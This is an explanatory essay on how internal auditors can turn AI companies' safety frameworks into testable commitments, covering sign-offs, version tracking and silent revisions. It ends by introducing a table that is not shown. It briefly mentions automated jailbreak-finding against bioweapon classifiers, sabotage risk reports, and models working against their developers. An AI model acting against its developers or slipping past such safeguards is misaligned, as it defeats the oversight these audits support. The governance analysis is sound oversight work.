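# Auditing AI Companies Against Their Own Safety Frameworks: How Commitments Become Testable Criteria

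## What safety frameworks promise and what an auditor needs

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company explains how it will manage severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building a biological weapon or a model that works against its own developers. Frameworks contain promises, for example that a particular officer will approve a release, that the company will publish a report every few months, or that certain protections will stay in place for as long as a model is in use. An auditor compares each promise with records of what the company did. This is difficult, mostly because companies write frameworks to explain their thinking to the public as well as to bind themselves, and much of the text is hard to audit against.

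Anthropic calls its safety framework a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such a document, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

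### From capability to safeguard

Most frameworks rest on an if-then rule. The company describes a level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold, tests whether its models have reached it, and promises stronger protections if they have. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ideally, in their view, a company measures both risk and how well its safeguards work. When the risk measure reaches a set level, the safeguard measure must reach its own. If it doesn't, the company pauses development or deployment until it does.

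Real frameworks are looser. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each area of risk it tracks. A model at the High threshold significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time, because it had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

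The other clauses that METR collected vary widely in how firmly they bind the companies. Meta writes that it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Amazon writes that its development team will apply "appropriate safeguards", which leaves the team to decide what is appropriate. Microsoft sorts models from low to critical risk by qualitative descriptions, and says it avoids numbers to stay flexible.

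Anthropic has moved away from the plain if-then rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, has a table with two columns for each threshold, one for what Anthropic itself plans to do and one for what it recommends to the whole industry. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry column on its own, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". An auditor who tested Anthropic against the industry column would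 therefore report breaches of commitments the company never made.

Thresholds can be intricate. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, with automation as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. In Anthropic's example, a baseline year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, one year brings two baseline years' progress, so effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough in itself.

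Someone at the company has to decide when all this has happened, and other duties depend on that decision. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026 in which Anthropic reported that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report, its periodic published assessment of its models' risks, if the report has significant redactions and covers a model that the company concludes has crossed the threshold. An auditor would want to know which model, if any, the November decision covers, but the wording does not make this clear.

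### What internal audit does

Internal audit is a unit inside a company, independent of the work it examines, that checks whether the company's controls work and reports to the board of directors. A control is any procedure meant to keep a risk within bounds, such as a required sign-off, an access list, or a monitoring system. Banks have had such units for decades. The proposal that AI companies should have them goes back to Jonas Schuett's 2023 paper *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Schuett argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that the developers did not seem to follow established practice in governing risk. An internal audit function could find risk practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett also acknowledged that audit adds friction,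 that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on its staff's ability to spot practices that fail.

Internal audit checks the work of both the safety team and the compliance team without doing either team's job. The safety team runs the evaluations, builds the safeguards and often drafts the risk assessment, so it cannot judge that work independently. The compliance team works out the company's obligations, advises the people who must meet them and tracks whether they do. It is also part of management, and its head usually answers to an executive who also wants the product to ship. The head of internal audit answers to the board, usually through its audit committee, even where an executive handles the unit's day-to-day administration.

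Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) shows why it matters whom an auditor reports to. Under the RSP, the RSO oversees implementation of the policy, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, receives reports of noncompliance and makes judgment calls on what the policy means. An auditor who reported to the RSO would be evaluating their own manager's work using that manager's interpretation of the policy.

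Outside reviewers are more independent than internal auditors but usually have less access. Anthropic requires that an organisation reviewing its Risk Reports have no financial interest in the company, and that the people doing the review have no close personal relationships with anyone there. Internal auditors could never meet such a standard because the company employs them, but they are there all year and can ask for records without negotiating a contract first. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example of the terms outsiders work under. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. It could redact non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose whether it had done so. The gap in access may be narrowing, as Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part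 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees.

Few frameworks give internal audit much of a role. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies before version 3 of Anthropic's policy came out, and seven got zero on internal audit involvement. The scores cover only what the companies had written down, so some may have internal auditors that their frameworks don't mention.

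### What makes a criterion suitable

An audit criterion specifies the desired state of whatever the auditor is examining, according to the Global Internal Audit Standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The auditor compares the actual state with the criterion, and a difference between them is a potential finding. The standards also expect the auditor to check whether the board and senior management have already set adequate criteria, and to use those if so. At an AI company, the published safety framework is the obvious candidate for such criteria.

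ISAE 3000, the international accountants' standard for assurance on subjects other than historical financial statements, is useful for judging whether a safety framework provides adequate audit criteria. It lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. The standard does not bind internal auditors, but each characteristic helps identify a different kind of problem in a safety framework.

- **Relevance.** The criterion produces information that helps the people who will rely on it to make decisions. A board deciding whether to trust a risk assessment learns little from a test of the report's formatting.
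- **Completeness.** It leaves out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change those decisions. Half a promise makes an incomplete criterion.
- **Reliability.** Different auditors who apply it in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it logs changes to its policy, keeps its own account from October 2024 of a round of evaluations that finished three days past a three-month interval. The company admitted in the same passage that the policy had defined the interval ambiguously, which means that another reader could have counted differently.
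- **Neutrality.** It is free from bias. If the people whose work is under audit choose the reading of a clause after the event, the criterion fails on this mark even if the reading is a sensible one.
- **Understandability.** The people who will rely on the result can understand it. "Highly capable" in Anthropic's policy has a meaning that a reader can find only by following a reference back to the thresholds table.

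California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

### Two promises from one page

Section 4 of the RSP, version 3.4, lists eight governance measures, two of which differ sharply in how easily an auditor could test them. In the third, Anthropic promises to share final, unredacted Risk Reports with "at least 200" employees. In the sixth, it promises to "regularly conduct an internal review of our implementation of this policy."

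An auditor can test the promise to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees as it stands. She needs the final report, the list of people who had access to the unredacted version, and staff records to exclude contractors and duplicate accounts. If at least 200 people remain, the company has kept its promise, and a second auditor with the same records would reach the same result. However, Anthropic gives no deadline for the sharing, and "share" could mean giving people access or having them open the file. The promise also doesn't specify which employees should receive the report. The policy presents this wide readership as a check on Anthropic's redactions, since these employees can raise concerns if the public version hides too much. Two hundred employees with no background in safety would meet the requirement but provide little check on the redactions, so the clause is a reliable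 criterion but a less relevant one.

The auditor also has to establish which version of the policy was in force on the day of the distribution. Anthropic went through six versions between January and July 2026. Until July 8, all regular-clearance staff were to get the unredacted report. Anthropic then lowered the number because some material had become too sensitive to share throughout a growing company. If regular-clearance staff number more than 300, a distribution to 300 of them would have broken the policy in June but complied with it in August. OpenAI's rules were also changing that year. In May, it published a companion Frontier Governance Framework to cover California and EU rules, with the Preparedness Framework remaining the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). By August, it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after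 the Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic's promise of a regular internal review is harder to test. Anthropic doesn't say how often the review happens, who does it, what it covers, or who receives the result. A review every year and a review every third year could both count as regular. If Anthropic had never done a review, that would be a failure on any reading, but otherwise two competent auditors could look at identical records and disagree. The review Anthropic has in mind might also be internal audit's own work, in which case the auditor would be testing her own work. The next item is more precise, promising a third-party review on "approximately an annual basis". To test the word "regularly", an auditor would need a recorded interpretation, which is a written reading that the parties agree on before testing starts.

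### Design and operation, process and substance

Once an auditor has a criterion, she can test the design and operation of the control behind it. She tests design by asking whether the company would keep its promise if everyone followed the procedure, and operation by asking whether people did follow it throughout the period. For the 200 employees, she would test design by examining how the company draws up the access list and whether the procedure could yield fewer than 200 names. She would test operation by checking who had access to a particular Risk Report. Auditors normally test design first, because a badly designed control can fail to protect anything even when everyone follows it.

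Sometimes an auditor can test only a control's design. Anthropic promises that staff can report noncompliance to more than one recipient, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. The auditor can inspect the reporting channel to confirm that staff have this choice. But if nobody filed a report during the audit period, she has no investigations to examine and cannot tell whether the company investigates promptly.

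The other distinction is between process tests and substance tests. In a process test, the auditor checks whether the right person did a required step on time. In a substance test, the auditor checks whether the resulting judgment or safeguard was sound. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the CEO and the RSO approve it. The CEO and the RSO then promptly share the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board. In a process test, the auditor would check whether the CEO and the RSO had the feedback when they approved the report, whether both approved it, and when the board and the Trust received the documents. In a substance test, the auditor would check whether the risk assessment is sound.

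METR did something close to a substance test in November 2026, when it reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Checking that the report had all the required signatures would not settle that disagreement.

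Some clauses call for both kinds of test. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers) "at least as robust" as its first generation. An auditor can use system logs to establish that the classifiers ran on all the traffic they should have covered, but somebody has to try to get past them to establish that they are as robust as the originals.

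## Turning policy text into a list of commitments

An auditor cannot test a safety framework as a whole. She needs a register that lists each commitment separately, with enough detail to show which records to ask for. Companies publish their frameworks as prose, so she usually has to build the register herself. Anthropic's early experience suggests that a register is worth building. In the October 2024 review that recorded its late evaluations, Anthropic found three other places where it had fallen short of the letter of its policy. In one, it had swapped the tasks in a test of model autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required. The company concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. A register would have listed that passage separately and given someone a reason to settle its meaning before the tests ran.

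### Collecting the documents

Companies make commitments in many places besides their frameworks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, and in February 2026 it published such a report for Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor who had read only the RSP would have left this commitment off the list. The auditor would also need to check whether the commitment still applies, because two weeks after publishing that report Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, which cover similar ground.

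At Anthropic she would also collect the Frontier Safety Roadmap and its archive of old goals, the Risk Reports, the policy on reporting noncompliance (public since March 2026), and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote for its legal duties. She would add the company's pledges to outsiders. On its Transparency Hub web page, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic matches its practices to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the Seoul summit commitments, a Seoul business pledge, and the Trusted Tech Alliance, an industry group.

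Auditors should be careful with summaries like the Hub, where Anthropic writes that its Risk Reports are "subject to review by independent external parties". The RSP requires outside review only for certain heavily redacted reports, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The auditor should use the RSP's wording as the criterion and record the looser summary, which could mislead the public even if the company fully follows its policy.

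### Splitting and sorting

The paragraph on noncompliance in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains nine commitments and one permission. Anthropic will maintain a process for staff to report problems, offer them more than one recipient, investigate promptly, correct the problems it substantiates, document the report and its findings, and protect the people who report. It will also update the board every quarter and notify the board promptly of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient will be a board member. The permission is that Anthropic "may" give public notice of a serious case. If the company kept eight of the commitments and broke one, a single verdict on the paragraph would hide the breach.

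There is no natural point at which to stop splitting policy text into smaller commitments. In *Silent Revision*, a paper on how safety frameworks change, Zhu (2026) counted 69 commitments in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, 41 in the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and 39 in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Another careful reader would get different totals. A workable rule for an audit is to keep splitting until no commitment can be only partly kept.

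The auditor then sorts the statements into commitments, goals, recommendations and descriptions. A commitment is something the company undertakes to do, a goal is something it hopes to achieve, and a recommendation is something it thinks developers in general should do. A description states how things are or what a term means. The verb is an unreliable clue. Anthropic writes that it "will work toward a practice" of outside review for its Risk Reports, which is a goal despite the "will". In one sentence on redactions, it promises to disclose that each one exists and says it will "aim to" justify them briefly, so the auditor has to split the sentence into a commitment and a goal.

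Descriptions of current practice are the hardest statements to classify. Anthropic states on its Hub that two-party controls protect its models. An auditor can check whether that was true on a given day, but if the company dropped the control a month later, it would not obviously have broken a promise. Zhu, however, treats a present-tense statement of practice as the strongest kind of commitment, because that is how companies express standing promises in policy documents. This seems right for a framework, since most readers would take "we do this" to mean "and we will go on doing it", but too strict for a web page that summarises current practice. The auditor should write down her rule for classifying descriptions and get agreement on it before she tests anything.

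For each commitment left after sorting, the auditor records the actor, the action, the trigger, the deadline, any exception and the evidence she expects to find. For example, Anthropic commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose risks of misalignment or automated research significantly beyond those of any model it has publicly analysed. The action and the deadline are clear. The trigger is the determination, not the model's first use, so she needs a dated record of that decision. The policy identifies the actor only as "we", so she would ask management to name a responsible person, because otherwise no one may be keeping the records.

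The table below sorts six statements from three companies.

| Document | Statement | Kind | Trigger or deadline | Evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Commitment | Date of the previous report | Publication dates of both reports |
| Anthropic, RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | Developers should argue strongly that even malicious insiders will get no significant help in causing catastrophe | Recommendation | Automated-research threshold | None, as Anthropic has not promised it |
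| Anthropic, Roadmap (October 19, 2026) | Build a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement | Goal | January 1, 2027 | A public update on whether Anthropic met it |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Have adequate safeguards before deploying a model at the High threshold | Commitment | OpenAI's decision that the model is High; before deployment | Dated decision, safeguard assessment, release date |
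| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Permission | None | None, unless OpenAI reports an evaluation |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (2025) | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Description of a threshold | None of its own | DeepMind's method for measuring the rate |

DeepMind's threshold is not itself a commitment, but it determines when other commitments apply, so the register should link it to them. It has also become harder to test. Zhu found that an earlier version gave "2x" as an example of the acceleration and 2020–2024 as the baseline, and that DeepMind removed both. DeepMind has since issued version 3.1, in which Zhu counted 27 material changes, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. An auditor at either company would check all these rows against the current text before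 using them.

### What Anthropic binds itself to

Anthropic has done some of the sorting itself by putting company plans and industry-wide recommendations in separate columns. It explains in a footnote that the plans column only summarises commitments from elsewhere in the policy and from related documents, so an auditor who copied lines straight from it would count some promises twice. She would also record some goals as commitments, because several of the column's "we will" statements come from the Roadmap, whose goals do not bind the company.

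In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund interpret this arrangement from outside the company. Anthropic used to frame all its commitments as unilateral, but a footnote contained what they call an escape clause, which let the company lower its protections if competitors lacked similar ones. Anthropic now makes a few promises that hold whatever anyone else does, which Williams and Freund call relatively modest. Their main example is maintaining the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. Overall, Anthropic now starts from weaker protections than before and has promised to strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

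An appendix to Anthropic's RSP contains conditional promises, which the register should list with their conditions. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will delay until it matches their protections. If a single competitor adopts a markedly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. In each case, the auditor needs the company's dated assessment of its competitors, because without one the auditor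 cannot tell whether the promise ever took effect.

Critics think this sorting leaves few meaningful commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. A register of version 3.4 would partly support him, because most of its unconditional commitments concern reports, reviews, approvals and notices, and few would stop a release. The biological and chemical protections are the main exception. Williams and Freund were also troubled at first that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they came to think that being honest about constraints was better than making promises the company would not keep. The new text is at least easier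 for an auditor to sort, because she no longer has to weigh a firm promise against a footnote.

### A goal that carries its own test

An auditor cannot report a missed goal as a broken commitment, but she can sometimes test whether the company met the goal. The best example so far is Anthropic's goal on red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weak points. In February 2026, the company aimed to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's protections) that matched or exceeded the collective ability of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. The goal, now in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), includes a completion test in which Anthropic would write a report on whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate than our bug bounty findings".

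Anthropic dates completion of the goal to October 6, 2026, and explained why on its Roadmap page on October 19 (Anthropic, 2026). It had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. The comparison covered eight bounty questions and three generations of classifier, for 24 pairings. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic judged that this met its test and removed the goal from the Roadmap.

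The result is impressive, but it doesn't quite match the wording of the goal. The goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic reported a comparison only on biological ones. It also compared the system with the best single submission on each question, which may not be the same as comparing it with the bounty findings "in aggregate". If fifty participants each found a different way past a classifier and the system found one stronger way, the system would win the comparison even though the participants together exposed more weaknesses. Anthropic could reasonably reply that the strongest attack matters most.

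Whoever is right, the company set the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result. Williams and Freund warned of this kind of problem when they said Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". An internal auditor could reduce the problem a little by asking for the report that the goal calls for, recomputing the 24 results from the original submissions, and checking whether the team settled on its comparison method before it saw the scores.

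Anthropic has also attached some firmer promises to its soft goals. Under the RSP, it will provide updates on whether it meets its goals, keep past Roadmaps available, and address in its Risk Reports any goal it failed to meet. Sometimes it has included a firm promise in the goal itself. When it set a goal of writing an internal report on data retention, it promised that within six weeks of finishing the report it would either publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't doing so. It finished the report on March 29, 2026, and announced on May 5, within the six weeks, that it wasn't publishing a new goal.

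The harder case is Anthropic's goal of keeping Claude's training in line with Claude's Constitution, the published document that sets out the model's intended character and values. The target date was October 1, 2026, and Anthropic retired the goal on October 19. It had tested its arguments about the model's alignment less extensively than it had intended, and it had stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Retiring the goal may have been sensible, but it doesn't show whether the goal was met. The auditor should still ask whether Anthropic had met it on October 1, because a miss belongs in the next Risk Report.

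### Promises that come in from other documents

Some commitments take their content from a document published later. In section 3.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promises that when a Risk Report describes protections the company has in place or plans to implement shortly, it will keep its future practice in line with the description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Each new Risk Report therefore adds commitments to the register, drawn from sentences that would only be descriptions in another document.

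Because of the "or", Anthropic breaks this promise only if its practice departs from the description in a noteworthy way and it fails to track and report the departure. Since it will generally report changes in the next Risk Report, a protection could lapse for months before the auditor can find a breach. The company also says it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk, which is weaker than a promise that they won't.

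The auditor would list the protections described in the latest report and compare each with current practice and with what the next report discloses. Anthropic's February 2026 report has one section on changes to protections and another reviewing Roadmap progress, so she knows where to look. The retired goal on Claude's Constitution shows why this comparison is useful. Anthropic had planned to describe its check on training data in its Risk Reports. If it described the check there as a current practice, then the decision to stop running it routinely is a change to report, even though the goal no longer exists.

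### The version in force on the day

An auditor judges each event against the policy text in force on the day it happened. Staff can only follow the rules they have, and if the auditor used the latest text, a company could erase a breach by editing its policy. The choice of version can change a finding, as Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14, 2026 shows. The report covers the company's models and actions up to July 15, 30 days before publication, which is the longest interval that version 3.4 of its policy permits. Anthropic introduced that allowance on July 8. Version 3.3 required it to assess risks as of the publication date, so omitting a model released on August 1 would be a gap under that version but not under version 3.4.

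An audit of Anthropic for the whole of 2026 therefore needs six sets of criteria. For continuous duties, the auditor splits the period at each effective date. She can't count on much notice of a change. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary, quotes the company's 2024 promise to update the public text before any change took effect, but under version 3.4 it may publish the new text on the effective date itself.

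In 2026 the Roadmap page listed September 15 as the deadline for part of a security project. On July 29, Anthropic corrected it to September 30, the date it had set in May. Anyone who copied the page in mid-July would have had the wrong deadline. Zhu found nine cases across the industry in which a company changed a file's text but kept the same address or version label, and in two of them the change was material. The auditor should therefore save each document on the day she reads it, along with its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the text.

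### What companies leave out when they revise

Zhu's study is a good reason for an auditor not to rely on changelogs to keep the register current when companies revise their frameworks. He collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks, together with each company's own account of what it had changed. He then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and marked a change as material if it altered the scope, threshold or trigger, actor, strength of obligation, extent of disclosure or consequence.

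Companies had published some account of the revision for eight of the pairs; the other four were all from xAI, which published none. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 118 of these entirely, and for another 134 they identified only the general kind of commitment affected, not how it had changed. Zhu calls the share of changes that go unidentified the silent revision rate. It is 30% (118 ÷ 392) if vague mentions count as disclosure and 64% ((118 + 134) ÷ 392) if they don't.

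Companies were also less likely to identify changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. These made up 230 (75%) of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs. Where a company gave an account of its changes, 70% of these went unidentified on the stricter count, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Longer accounts identified few additional changes, and accounts with more separate items did somewhat better, though eight pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion. Anthropic explained its reasons at length when it moved from version 2.2 to 3.0, but left 58 of 86 material changes unidentified on the stricter count, including the removal of a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards.

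The numbers warrant some caution because Zhu was the only human coder, and the language models that did the first pass and the reliability checks were all versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies under study. The models agreed well on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but much less on whether the company had announced it or only hinted at it, so the 64% is less reliable than it looks. The rate falls to 49% if one counts whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments. The most important finding for an auditor still held in seven of the eight pairs, where weakenings were harder to spot than strengthenings.

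An auditor can track changes between versions of a policy with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic publishes one for most of its recent revisions. When Zhu traced every change from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material ones, while the changelog entries alone left two unidentified. Where no redline exists, the auditor can make one by comparing the two files, then go through the old register of commitments line by line to find where each one went.

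### Two documents under California law

The choice of text has had legal consequences in California since January 1, 2026, when Senate Bill 53 began requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days, although, as Zhu points out, the law does not define "material modification". The law also leaves the choice of protections largely to the company. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it relied on disclosure rather than technical mandates. Since each company writes its own commitments, one that promises less gives the state less to enforce.

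In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to cover SB 53 and other legal requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such plans. Anthropic explained in its announcement that the RSP would remain its voluntary policy, reflecting what it considers best practice even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In the RSP, Anthropic says it wants to keep that document focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most rather than expand it to cover all its obligations.

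Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the arrangement in a list of complaints about Anthropic. He called the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the RSP, with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, replied to the list and, according to Mowshowitz, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. That defense has some merit, because if every ambitious promise exposed a company to fines, its lawyers would advise it to make fewer. But much then depends on the voluntary RSP staying ambitious, and Anthropic can amend it without having to justify the change to California.

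If Calvin is right, the 30-day promise about risky internal models exists only in the RSP, and breaking it would embarrass Anthropic but might not be illegal. The auditor should therefore record which document each commitment comes from and whether Anthropic has a legal duty to keep it. The compliance framework may lack that promise, but it covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, none of which has a threshold in version 3.4 of the RSP. According to Zhu, Anthropic's promises about security audits also moved from the RSP to the compliance framework with version 3.0, and the company's account of the revision didn't mention the move. An auditor who read only the RSP would conclude that Anthropic had dropped those promises.

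Anthropic praised SB 53 as a law under which companies could not quietly abandon their commitments. Zhu compared revisions from before and after the law took effect and found that the rate of silent changes had not fallen. On the stricter count, it was 60% before and 67% after. The evidence is thin, with only three pairs of versions before and five after. It is also little evidence about Anthropic's legal duty, because Zhu measured changes to the RSP, which the company does not treat as its SB 53 framework.

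The compliance framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the texts of the first three from the portal where it published them. Outsiders can read the company's account of what changed but cannot check it. An internal auditor can ask for the old files, but until she has them she has no criteria for judging what happened while those versions were in force.

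## Testing approvals and notifications

Approvals are harder to test than they look, because a signature proves only that somebody signed something. Besides checking that the signature exists, the auditor has to find out what the approver signed and when, what information they had at the time, and whether they could still have refused.

### The sign-offs in Anthropic's policy

Under section 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, the CEO and the RSO approve a Risk Report and decide whether the development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. Before they decide, the company sends them any external feedback along with the internal feedback.

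After the approval, Anthropic only has to inform the board and the Trust. It doesn't need their agreement, and it doesn't promise to inform them before it publishes the report or releases a model. The list of things to share with them also omits outside feedback, so Anthropic could comply without showing the board an outside expert's criticism of the draft.

Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for an argument that its own systems add relatively little risk given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to move forward, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This is the only point in the process where Anthropic needs approval from anyone besides the CEO and the RSO, so the auditor should spend more time on it than on the ordinary signatures. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether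 the argument played a major role, and it doesn't promise to record that decision.

The rules on what a report must contain give the auditor some help. Anthropic has to include an analysis of its competitors when it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead "partly" by marginal risk, so a report could include this analysis without needing the board's approval. Whenever the analysis appears, she should ask for a dated decision on how much it mattered. She can also read the report's argument without the comparison. If the rest no longer supports going ahead, the comparison probably played more than a minor role.

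Each Risk Report covers models that are already public, so its approval will often come after the releases it discusses and doesn't count as approval of them. To test whether a release was approved, the auditor has to use the RSO's general duty to approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions. Anthropic doesn't define "relevant" or list the documents the RSO must see first. If Anthropic starts using a risky model internally between two reports, the next report must discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. The auditor can compare this account with the records from the time.

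Two other sign-offs belong on the register. The board approves changes to the RSP in consultation with the Trust, and since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers. Consultation is weaker than approval, but the Trust still needs to have seen the draft before the board voted, so the auditor would ask when the Trust received it.

### The chains at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

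At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews a Capabilities Report with the test results and, where the model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report on how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG makes a recommendation, and "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair, and it can decide without the SAG's participation. A missing recommendation therefore doesn't prove that the decision broke the framework, though the SAG would still have failed in its duty to review every covered deployment.

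OpenAI's board can reverse a decision after leadership has made it. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. If nobody has used this power, the auditor can't test it, but she can test whether the committee had the information in time to use it. A committee that learns of a decision on launch day has little chance to delay the launch.

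OpenAI has since added a safety review at each step from research to internal use to public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The Preparedness Framework requires the SAG to review covered deployments. The auditor should first check whether OpenAI has replaced the framework. If it hasn't, she should hold OpenAI to that requirement and treat the newer post as a description of its practice.

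OpenAI also treats comparisons with competitors differently from Anthropic. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must stay more protective than the other developer and publicly acknowledge the change. An auditor would look for that public statement at OpenAI, rather than the vote by the board and the Trust that she would look for at Anthropic.

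The approval chain is hardest to trace in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1. A model that reaches none of the company's capability levels automatically counts as acceptable. If it reaches one, the company assesses whether its protections have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For the most serious levels it also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The rules for accepting risk say "we assess" without naming an approver. A footnote lets "the appropriate governance function" approve some low-risk releases, for example to a few trusted testers, without a full capability assessment. A ConductAtlas summary says a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release, which the auditor would check against the version in force. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary,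 calls the new section on governance thin. The auditor would need Google's internal rules to find out which body had the authority at the time.

The table gives the criteria an auditor could write for each approval.

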